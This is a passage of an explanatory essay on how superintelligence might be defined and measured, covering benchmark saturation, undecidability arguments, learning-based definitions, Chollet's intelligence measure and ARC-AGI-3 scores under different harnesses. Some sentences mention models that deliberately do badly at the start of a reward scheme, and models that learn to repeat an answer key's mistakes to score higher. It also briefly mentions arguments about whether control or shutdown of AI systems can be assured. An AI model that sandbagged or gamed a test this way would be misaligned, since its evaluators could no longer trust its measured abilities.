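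If the developers improved the system from 90 to 100 in its 14 best domains and left the weak ones unchanged, its average would rise further, to 89.35, while its coverage stayed at 70%. An average lets a system make up for being worse than people at some things by being extremely good at others, which is a good reason to use coverage when the definition says "virtually all domains".

Averaging ability across domains can also make superintelligence surprisingly easy to reach. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Yampolskiy pointed out that machines could already translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. He argued that a single system combining all such abilities would on average outperform any person across all possible problem domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. He called a similar result, that modern AI was already smarter than any human, "somewhat controversial".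 Few people would call a 2020 machine superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, since it did much worse than an ordinary adult in many domains.

The result of an average also depends on the weights. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score, which avoids choosing domains by averaging an agent's performance over all computable tasks. Simpler tasks, meaning those that a shorter program can describe, get more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest such program halves the weight, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, and many computable tasks are of no interest to people. Genewein and colleagues use it only as a theoretical guide and suggest that it could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest, but someone would then have to list those tasks.

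A system with 70% coverage is hardly narrow, but it isn't fully general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for such cases in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticise *Levels of AGI* for treating generality as either narrow or general, and propose five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered.

Examiners could also report two numbers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes a proposal by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues to measure generality and capability separately. Generality concerns how the tasks an agent can solve are distributed, and capability concerns how difficult a task it can manage on average. For the invented system, examiners could similarly report 70% coverage and an average lead of 12.35 points. People who disagree about the pass mark could then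 at least agree on the measurements.

### What a full score shows

Existing benchmarks are better for showing that a system has matched human performance than for measuring how far it exceeds it. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Genewein and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report found both faster progress and saturation across many benchmarks in recent years.

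Suppose the best human scores 96 on a 100-question test and a machine scores 100. A machine that could answer much harder questions would also score 100, because the test contains no such questions, so a full score shows only a minimum level of ability.

Tests based on how long a task a system can complete also can't measure ability beyond the longest task in the set. If that task takes a skilled person 20 hours and the system completes every task, the examiners learn that its limit is above 20 hours, but not how far above.

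Many tests stop near human level because people designed them to measure people. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who observes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform, since including the others "would be pointless". Some tests of AI also use a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* offers a way to measure whether a system matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. If a system fully met this standard, examiners would still need other evidence to call it superintelligent.

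Mistakes in the answer key can further lower the score a system can reach by answering correctly. If the key is wrong on three questions out of 100, a system that gets everything right will score 97, and one that has learned to repeat the key's mistakes may score higher. A few bad questions made little difference when systems were far below human level, but they can account for the entire gap between two systems that score near the top.

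Ratings from contests between players have no upper limit, unlike scores on a fixed test. In the Elo rating system used in chess, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a machine wins every game against the human champion, those games show only that its lead is large. But the machine can also play a slightly weaker machine, which can play a weaker one still, and so on down to the champion. Adding up the rating gaps along this chain gives an estimate of the first machine's lead over the champion, provided that the ratings behave consistently from one end to the other. It is difficult to find a similar contest for fields such as medicine or history.

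Examiners can also use problems that nobody has solved, as long as they can check the solutions. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results from AI systems, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force. They also mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Other AI systems they cite found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

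Such results can show ability above what people have managed so far, and checking a proof by computer doesn't require examiners as clever as the system. They are weaker evidence of the size of the lead, because a problem may have stayed open partly because few people worked on it. A list of successes also omits how many problems the systems tried and failed to solve. The examples come mainly from mathematics and software, where checking is unusually easy, so they provide little evidence of ability across virtually all domains.

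A system can also perform worse in use than in a test. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator, was at Level 3, but thought it might reach only Level 2 in practice because most people found it too hard to write instructions that produced its best pictures. They base their levels on what a system can do, so that legal or commercial obstacles to using it don't affect its rating. But they also want tests to approximate realistic use, and for a system like DALL-E 2 these aims could lead to different ratings.

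### Could a general procedure recognise superintelligence?

A more theoretical objection is that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is superintelligent. The argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can solve it for every program.

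Suppose a detector can correctly determine whether any program is superintelligent, and that at least one superintelligent program, S, is possible. Take any program P and write a new program, Q, that runs P to the end, ignores the result and then does everything S would do. Q is superintelligent if P stops, but if P runs forever, Q never gets past running P and so isn't superintelligent. The detector could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops. No program can do this in every case, so the detector can't exist.

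Rice's theorem says that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property depends only on the function the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem would apply to superintelligence if it were such a property. According to Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that people can't in general ensure control over intelligent systems, because a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem. Fox builds on their work but disagrees with part of it, and argues that Rice's theorem doesn't in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as intelligence.

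Speed is one reason to doubt that the theorem applies. Two programs can compute the same function even if one answers in a second and the other takes a billion years. Hardly anyone would call the slower one superintelligent, so superintelligence depends on more than the function a program computes.

A time limit also defeats the argument about Q. If a superintelligence has to answer every question within an hour, the examiners can run Q for an hour and see whether it answers, without knowing whether P will ever stop. Similarly, they could give a system 100 tasks in each of 20 domains, allow an hour for each task and score the results. The test would take 2,000 hours on one computer, or an hour on 2,000 computers, and it would always finish. A definition with a fixed set of tasks, a time limit and a scoring rule that always gives an answer is therefore decidable.

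The drawback is that the result is certain only for the tasks in the test. If a system passes all 2,000 tasks, and they are a random sample of a much larger collection, the examiners can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 0.15% of that collection. They can't extend this figure to tasks of a different kind.

Examiners may sometimes be able to prove more by studying how a particular system works. Fox notes that a formal proof may well be possible for certain systems and requirements, such as people's ability to turn the system off. The halting problem does not rule out such proofs. No single method can tell whether every program will stop, but anyone can see that a program that counts from one to ten and then exits will stop.

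## Superintelligence as a superior learner

On the learning view, a system is superintelligent because of how well it learns after its developers release it. It might therefore do badly on most tests of the ability threshold at release, as the accounting firm's Novice would.

### Sutskever's 15-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was puzzled that AI models did so well on difficult tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. The models also made strange mistakes. A user would ask a model to fix a bug, and it would introduce a second one. When the user complained, the model would apologise and bring back the first.

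Sutskever explained this partly by saying that models generalise much worse than people, so what they learn on one task helps them less on others. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then on variations of those problems. The two students might score about the same in a contest, although the first practised a hundred times as much.

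People may learn some skills quickly because evolution has prepared them. Sutskever notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. He doesn't think evolution explains how people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent, so he infers that people have better learning methods than machines do. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people invented mathematical notation and programming languages and presumably shaped them to suit human minds.

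Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. People wanted an AI that could do everything. Pre-training, the large initial stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, later reinforced the picture of AGI as a finished mind, because more of it made models better at almost everything at once. Sutskever thinks the ideas of AGI and pre-training both overshot. By that standard, a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

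He therefore imagines releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little but be a great student, and its developers would send it to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job.

Patel came closest to a definition when he contrasted a finished mind that knows how to do every job with "a mind which can learn to do every single job", and suggested that Sutskever meant the learner when he spoke of superintelligence. Sutskever answered "Yes", so he clearly accepted the idea, but he may not have endorsed every detail of Patel's wording.

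"Every single job" could mean any job the system is given, or all of them together. An able person could probably learn most jobs if they had to learn only one, but nobody could learn them all, since 500 occupations at three years each would take 1,500 years. The wording also doesn't require the system to learn faster than people do. Later in the interview, Patel described the system as one that can learn as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever forecast when it might arrive without correcting the description.

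Sutskever also uses the word more loosely. In the same interview he said there could be many "narrow superintelligent AIs", such as one that is extremely good at litigation. Patel objected that a human-like learner could learn any field. Sutskever agreed, but thought that a rival that had already put a lot of computing power and experience into litigation would be too far ahead to be worth competing with. Each system would then be narrow because of what it had learned, not because it was unable to learn other fields. The 2023 description he wrote with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman did not mention learning.

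### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition of a superior learner. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. The paper, co-written by Yann LeCun, formerly a leader of Meta's AI research, proposes measuring SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. It offers SAI to replace AGI as the field's goal, not to define superintelligence.

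Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The capability axis distinguishes between systems that can do a task as soon as they are switched on and systems that can learn to do it. The scope axis has four positions: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Definitions of superintelligence fit on the same axes.

| Scope | Can already do it | Can learn to do it |
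|---|---|---|
| Anything important | Bostrom's 2014 definition | SAI |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter, on AGI | Patel's wording |

The definitions in each row cover roughly the same tasks but differ on whether the system must already be able to do them. Patel contrasted his learner with the charter's AGI, which he remembered as able to do every job. The charter's bar is lower, because it refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The axes also leave out how far the system must surpass humans. Bostrom's definition requires a large margin, while SAI only has to exceed humans.

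Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the word "general" because they think a useful goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that definitions of general intelligence fail at least one of these tests. They argue that definitions modelled on people are inconsistent because people are not general. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest human chess player, but he is bad at chess compared with the best computers. Definitions that cover every computable task are consistent but not feasible, because resources are finite. For example, 1,000 units of energy split equally among ten tasks would give each 100 units, but split among a million tasks would give each only 0.001. Intelligence defined by performance is hard to measure because the list of tasks never ends.

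Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claim that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible combinations of answers. If a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each combination at random, the shortest way to describe it is to list every assignment, and nobody could memorise that list.

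But nobody needs to learn such a rule either. Almost all possible problems are random in this way, so failing at them doesn't show that people lack generality in the ordinary sense, which concerns tasks with some pattern. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single algorithm works best on every problem. But one system could still be the best at every problem people care about, if those problems have enough in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but they stress that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other.

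SAI avoids much of the resource problem because a learner needs to spend energy only on the tasks that come up. But the definition sets no time limit, so a system that needed 10,000 years to overtake people at each task would meet it and still score very poorly on the proposed measure. Goldfeder and colleagues also do not specify which tasks outside the human domain count as useful.

They also expect specialised systems to prevail over general ones, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. "Any task" in their definition must then mean whichever task someone chooses, since a system that had mastered every task would be the generalist they argue against. The competing companies Sutskever describes would end up much the same way, each with a capable learner specialised in a different field.

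### Other people who hold the view

In a talk in October 2025, Rafael Rafailov, a researcher at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, came close to defining superintelligence as the capacity to learn. "I believe that the first superintelligence will be a superhuman learner," he said, according to VentureBeat. Unlike Sutskever's 15-year-old, this system is explicitly meant to learn better than people. It would propose theories, design experiments to test them and revise the theories afterwards. But Rafailov was predicting which kind of superintelligence would come first, not defining the term, so one can accept his prediction and still define superintelligence by ability.

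David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, left the company around the start of 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. "Endlessly learning" would be partly redundant if "superintelligence" already meant a superior learner. The Decoder explains the word in terms of ability, as AI that surpasses humans in every meaningful way.

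Silver told WIRED that a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics by itself, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, which quotes him in Portuguese. This defines superintelligence by what it achieves, though a system could hardly achieve this without learning things that nobody could teach it.

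Sequoia Capital, one of his investors, uses a separate term for the learning ability. It calls the planned system a "superlearner" and defines superlearning as the ability to go on discovering knowledge and skills endlessly without relying on human data. The definition doesn't require speed, so a very slow learner could qualify if it never stopped. It also excludes learners that rely on human data, though the source of the data has little to do with how good a learner is. A medical student who learns from textbooks may be a better learner than one who tries to work out anatomy alone.

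Silver's confidence comes partly from Go. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself instead of from human games, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* credits this change with raising the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A 1,300-point lead corresponds to roughly 1,800 wins for every loss. But a Go program can play millions of games, and the rules determine each winner. A system that invented a new form of government would get far fewer trials, and people would disagree about the results.

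Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, outlines a design in which every component learns continually, and describes how superintelligence could arise from such a system's experience. The Tech (2026) reported on a lecture at MIT in which he argued that agents that learn while in use are the key to true AI, and noted that he has called large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. In both cases, Sutton treats learning from experience as the way to reach superintelligence, not as its definition.

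In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's interview about the lab, neither man uses the word "superintelligence". Sutton speaks of "true intelligence" and objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual. The lab relies on what the two call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. A system can therefore hold only rough approximations of the world and has to keep adjusting them to its current surroundings. Javed concludes that no single system could learn everything. He and Sutton expect one design to produce many minds that learn different things from different experiences.

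A company's mission statement is weaker evidence for either sense, because companies that aim to create superintelligence can disagree about what it is. Fortune (2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence, like other recent AI start-ups, states this aim as its mission. Of these researchers, Sutskever comes closest to using "superintelligence" to mean the learner itself. Rafailov, Silver and Sutton mostly treat exceptional learning as a feature of superintelligence or the way to reach it.

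### Weak and strong forms

The claim that superintelligence is the capacity to learn has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, any system that learns from new data qualifies. In the strong form, the system has to learn faster than people do, learn more kinds of things, or reach a higher level of ability.

The weak form can't be right as a definition, because it covers anything that adapts from new data. That includes a spam filter that an email company retrains every night on the messages users reported that day, and a video site's recommendation system that adjusts its suggestions after every click. It also includes gifted children, and squirrels, which, as Sutton remarks, keep finding new ways into bird feeders. Presumably no one who uses the weak form to explain superintelligence wants to include all of these.

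| | Spam filter | Recommendation system | Gifted child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts from new data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns faster than people | In time, but not in examples | In time, but not in examples | Faster than most |
| Learns more kinds of thing than people | No | No | More than most |
| Reaches a higher level than people | Perhaps, at one task | Probably, at one task | Not yet |

The strong form does better, but it depends on how the three conditions combine. Suppose the filter processes 100,000 reported messages a night. A person reading one every ten seconds would need more than eleven days nonstop, so the filter learns faster if the examiners count hours. It may learn more slowly if they count examples, because a person can often recognise a new scam after seeing it once. If the filter ends up better than people at catching spam, it also reaches a higher level. A definition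 that required only one of the three conditions would therefore count a spam filter as superintelligent.

Requiring breadth excludes the filter and the recommendation system, because each learns a single narrow task however much data it gets. Sutton's example of software that learns from experience to route data packets across the internet would not qualify for the same reason, even if it never stopped improving.

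The gifted child is harder to exclude because she learns more quickly and more widely than most people. She would count as superintelligent if the strong form compared her with average learners, so it has to compare a system with the best human learners.

This higher standard is a problem for the account that Sutskever accepted, because a system that learns only as well as a human doesn't learn better than the best human students. It could still come to know far more than any of them, since it can keep learning for longer than one career and many copies of it can learn at once. But a student of ordinary talent with the same time and number of copies would have that advantage too. SAI instead requires a system to be able to reach a higher level than people at any human task. That covers level and breadth, while speed counts only in the measure that Goldfeder and colleagues propose.

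### What "adapts" can mean

Both forms also depend on what counts as adapting. Suppose that on Monday an accountant corrects an AI system's mistake about how her firm records leases. The correction could affect the system in at least six ways.

| Kind of adaptation | What changes | Where the correction has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The current input | The same conversation |
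| Stored notes | A file outside the model | Any session that loads the file |
| Weights updated in use | One copy's weights | That copy, from then on |
| Lessons pooled across copies | Weights that all copies share | Every copy, after the next update |
| Retraining by the developer | The next version's weights | Everyone who uses the new version |
| A changed learning method | How the system makes later changes | Whatever it learns afterwards |

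In-context learning, which Javed describes as a change in the model's state, ends with the conversation. Notes last longer, but they suit facts better than skills, because an experienced accountant's judgment is harder to write down than a sentence about leases. Rafailov complained that a coding agent may spend a day working out how a large program fits together, add a feature, then have to work it out again the next day. In his words, "every day is their first day of the job". Good notes would save the agent some of that work, though it would still have to start each day by reading them.

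Updating the weights during use comes closest to what Sutton and Javed want. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a new lesson damages old knowledge. According to Javed, this happens if a developer simply updates the whole model on a single example. Sutton's proposed cure begins by giving each weight its own step size, a number that controls how far the weight moves:

new weight = old weight + step size × suggested change

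If a weight is 0.50 and the suggested change is 0.20, a step size of 0.5 moves it to 0.60, while a step size of 0.001 moves it only to 0.5002. The system would learn the step sizes as well as the weights. Most step sizes would be tiny, so the lesson about leases would change a few relevant weights and barely affect the rest.

The other part of the cure is an algorithm called continual backprop. Standard training starts from random weights, and Sutton says their useful variety eventually runs out. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which of them help. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but says that combining these methods well is work for the next couple of years. Javed adds that developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply the methods to an existing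 one, because the model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge.

Pooling lessons across copies already happens in a limited way. As Javed understands it, the coding company Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of people who use its autocomplete model, then updates the model once on the whole batch. The large batch helps to avoid forgetting. Javed counts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, since a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's preferences. The accountant's firm may record leases differently from every other firm, and a shared update could easily override her correction.

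Patel imagines pooling on a much larger scale, where copies of a single model learn different jobs and then combine what they have learned. If 1,000 copies each learned a new job in six months, the combined model would know 1,000 jobs and have 500 years of experience, even if no copy learned faster than a person. This assumes that the copies' lessons don't overwrite each other when developers combine them, which would be catastrophic forgetting on a larger scale. Sutton also expects developers to copy trained agents and let the copies continue from where the original left off. A company that needed another doctor could then copy an agent that had already learned the job, so only the earliest copies would resemble Sutskever's 15-year-old.

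Today's models usually improve when their developers retrain them, and people disagree about whether this counts as learning by the system. Rafailov quoted a saying that learning is something an intelligent being does, while training is something done to it. Javed asked who would produce the artificial training data for the next model if the engineers at the big AI companies all went on holiday. His question is also a useful general test, because any improvement that continued without the engineers would be the system's own. A spam filter that retrains automatically every night would keep learning during the holiday, while a far more capable chatbot with frozen weights would not.

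The remaining kind of adaptation is meta-learning, or learning to learn, which changes the learning method itself. Sutton's adjustable step sizes are one example, and Rafailov proposes another. Developers now reward a model for solving a hard mathematics problem and then discard any ideas it developed along the way. He would instead give the model an advanced textbook, let it work through the exercises chapter by chapter, and reward its progress rather than the number of problems it solves. A model that improved from 20% to 70% would then receive more reward than one that scored 90% throughout. The scheme would need some protection against models deliberately doing badly at the start.

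Rafailov thinks most of the necessary architecture already exists and that developers mainly lack the right data and objectives. Sutton thinks current deep learning needs fundamentally new ideas, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Either way, a better learning method can be hard to distinguish from more knowledge. If a system took ten days to learn one firm's bookkeeping and five to learn another's, it may have learned the second faster only because the firms were similar. Faster progress in an unrelated subject, such as organic chemistry, would be stronger evidence that the system had become a better learner.

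## How learning ability is measured

A test of learning ability must separate what a system learns during the test from what it knew beforehand. A system that masters a firm's bookkeeping in a day may be an excellent learner, or its developers may have trained it on a thousand similar firms. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a way to separate the two and defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency.

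### Chollet's measure

Chollet distinguishes between an intelligent system, which learns, and the "skill programs" it produces. For example, a method for training networks to play games would be an intelligent system, and a trained network that plays one of those games would be a skill program. Skill is a property of the program, defined as the average score it would get if the examiners could run their test infinitely many times.

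The measure also uses three quantities that depend on the shortest program that could do the task well enough. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long.

Priors are the share of the program that the system already contains when training starts. If someone with access to the system at that point could write the 1,000-bit program with only 700 more bits, the system's priors are 0.3. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts.

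Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training, again as a share of the 1,000 bits. Information counts only until the system has learned it. In a course of 100 lessons, a fast learner that gets everything it needs from the first ten gains no experience from the other 90, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them. The slow learner's experience can exceed 1, because a fact it hasn't yet learned counts again each time a lesson includes it.

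Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that the system has to work out for itself because neither its priors nor the simplest program with a perfect training score supplies it. Suppose the training data contain two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

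In simplified form, the quantities combine like this:

*I* = average over tasks of [*V* × *S* × *G* ÷ (*P* + *E*)]

*I* is the system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks. For each task, *V* is the value the examiners place on it, *S* is the skill the system must reach, *G* is the generalisation difficulty, *P* is the system's priors and *E* is its experience. The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, and gives a lower score to a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time.

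A system that can already do a task when training starts has almost nothing left to generalise, so *G* and the score are both close to zero. The accounting firm's Expert would therefore score very low, however many specialists it beats. Chollet accepts this because he considers high skill and high intelligence to be different things. He claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

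### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems learn to classify invoices with the required 90% accuracy, one after 10,000 practice episodes and the other after 100. Both start with no relevant priors, and each episode offers 1% of the information in a solution. *V* and *S* are the same for both, so they don't affect the comparison.

| System | *P* | *E* | *G* | *G* ÷ (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
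| Slow learner | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Fast learner | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast learner, after practice on similar tasks | 0.998 | Small | At most 0.002 | At most about 0.002 |

The fast learner scores 100 times as much as the slow one. But if it had already practised on thousands of nearly identical tasks, and so began the test with 99.8% of a solution, it would score less than the slow learner, even though it still needed only 100 episodes.

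Most of the fall in the fast learner's score comes from *G*. *P* can't exceed 1, so raising it alone would have cut the score by no more than half. But if the system already contains 99.8% of a solution, at most 0.2% can be left for it to generalise.

The ranking depends on how similar the earlier tasks were. If they had supplied 90% of a solution instead of 99.8%, the fast learner could still score up to about 0.11 and win easily. In practice, examiners can't measure that share. Chollet considers it generally impractical to quantify priors in full, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks where they can all reach a fixed level of skill. The most intelligent system is then the one that needs the least experience to reach that level.

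He built a test on this principle, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or soon after, such as the idea that objects persist. They don't rely on language or anything learned in school.

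Developers can still prepare for such a test by training their models on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this has happened, either on purpose or incidentally. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 with a prompt that didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still used the right colours, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. A high score may then reflect practice more than an ability to adapt.

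### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a better test would let test-takers interact with each task and would score them by how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, works somewhat like this. It consists of short video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

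ARC Prize tells an AI model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit an action. The model must work out what it controls, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

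The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people completed each one, not that a typical person can complete them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect the baseline.

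For a completed level, the score is:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The official test stops a system at five times the baseline. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, but the total for a game can't exceed 100%.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. Another system that completes four levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores a quarter of 10/15, or about 17%. The second system scores lower even though it has worked out much more of the game.

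In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, the foundation equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two overlap, but a player still needs some actions after learning the rules. Suppose a level takes 40 moves for someone who knows the solution, and the median person spends another 10 exploring. A system that spends 20 exploring needs twice as much experience to learn the level but scores (50 ÷ 60)², or 69%. If the solution took only 5 moves, the same system would score (15 ÷ 25)², or 36%.

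### From 0.50% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% using ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model remembers and which tools it can use.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score on semi-private games |
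|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation did not have enough time to test the model at its highest reasoning setting, where it may have scored higher.

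ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the last two rows. Under the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier model, although the two figures came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

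OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that memory made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

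The weights stayed the same in both comparisons, so the extra points came from what the harness let the model retain. The memory features did not contain the rules of the games, which the model still had to discover, so adapting required both the model and the memory. Wiping a student's memory after every question would hide their ability to learn. For the same reason, the Provider Adapter result seems the better estimate of what Astra can learn, while the Standard result is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

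One of ARC Prize's results complicates this explanation. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2% in the Standard harness. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, may therefore matter more than retained reasoning. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for compaction and retained reasoning.

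A harness can also contain strategies that people devised for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. In such cases, the researchers did part of the adapting. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considers it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

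Developers have reported similar gains with other models. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims 99.95% for Opus 5. Outsiders can normally test only on the public games, so this score probably isn't comparable with the official 30.16%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a self-reported score from July 2026 of 100% on the public games. ARC Prize warns against treating such scores as progress towards AGI, and has released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

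At the end of October, EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two scores for Astra. Scores can be much lower under tighter limits. In November, the system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 on hidden competition games with one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access.

The same paper argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, a low score may reflect trouble making out the objects in the grid instead of slow learning. ARC Prize reached the opposite conclusion about frontier models, because Opus 4.6 could play well from the same grids when it had the right strategy. Both could be right about the systems they studied, since a small offline program may have trouble with perception even if a large commercial model doesn't.

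### Learning that lasts

ARC Prize designed its games so that people could finish each one in about 20 minutes. The score doesn't measure whether a system could still play a game a week later, or whether learning a second game would make it worse at the first. Chollet's formula has the same limitation, because it assumes the system returns to its initial state before each new task. He says one could extend it to cover lifelong learning.

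The results also come from different kinds of adaptation. OpenAI's two settings improved in-context learning by keeping more of the model's earlier work, or a summary of it, in the current input.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols. It also kept notes and checked its predictions against what happened. External memory like this can outlast a session, but it could help in a later one only if the harness loaded the files. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

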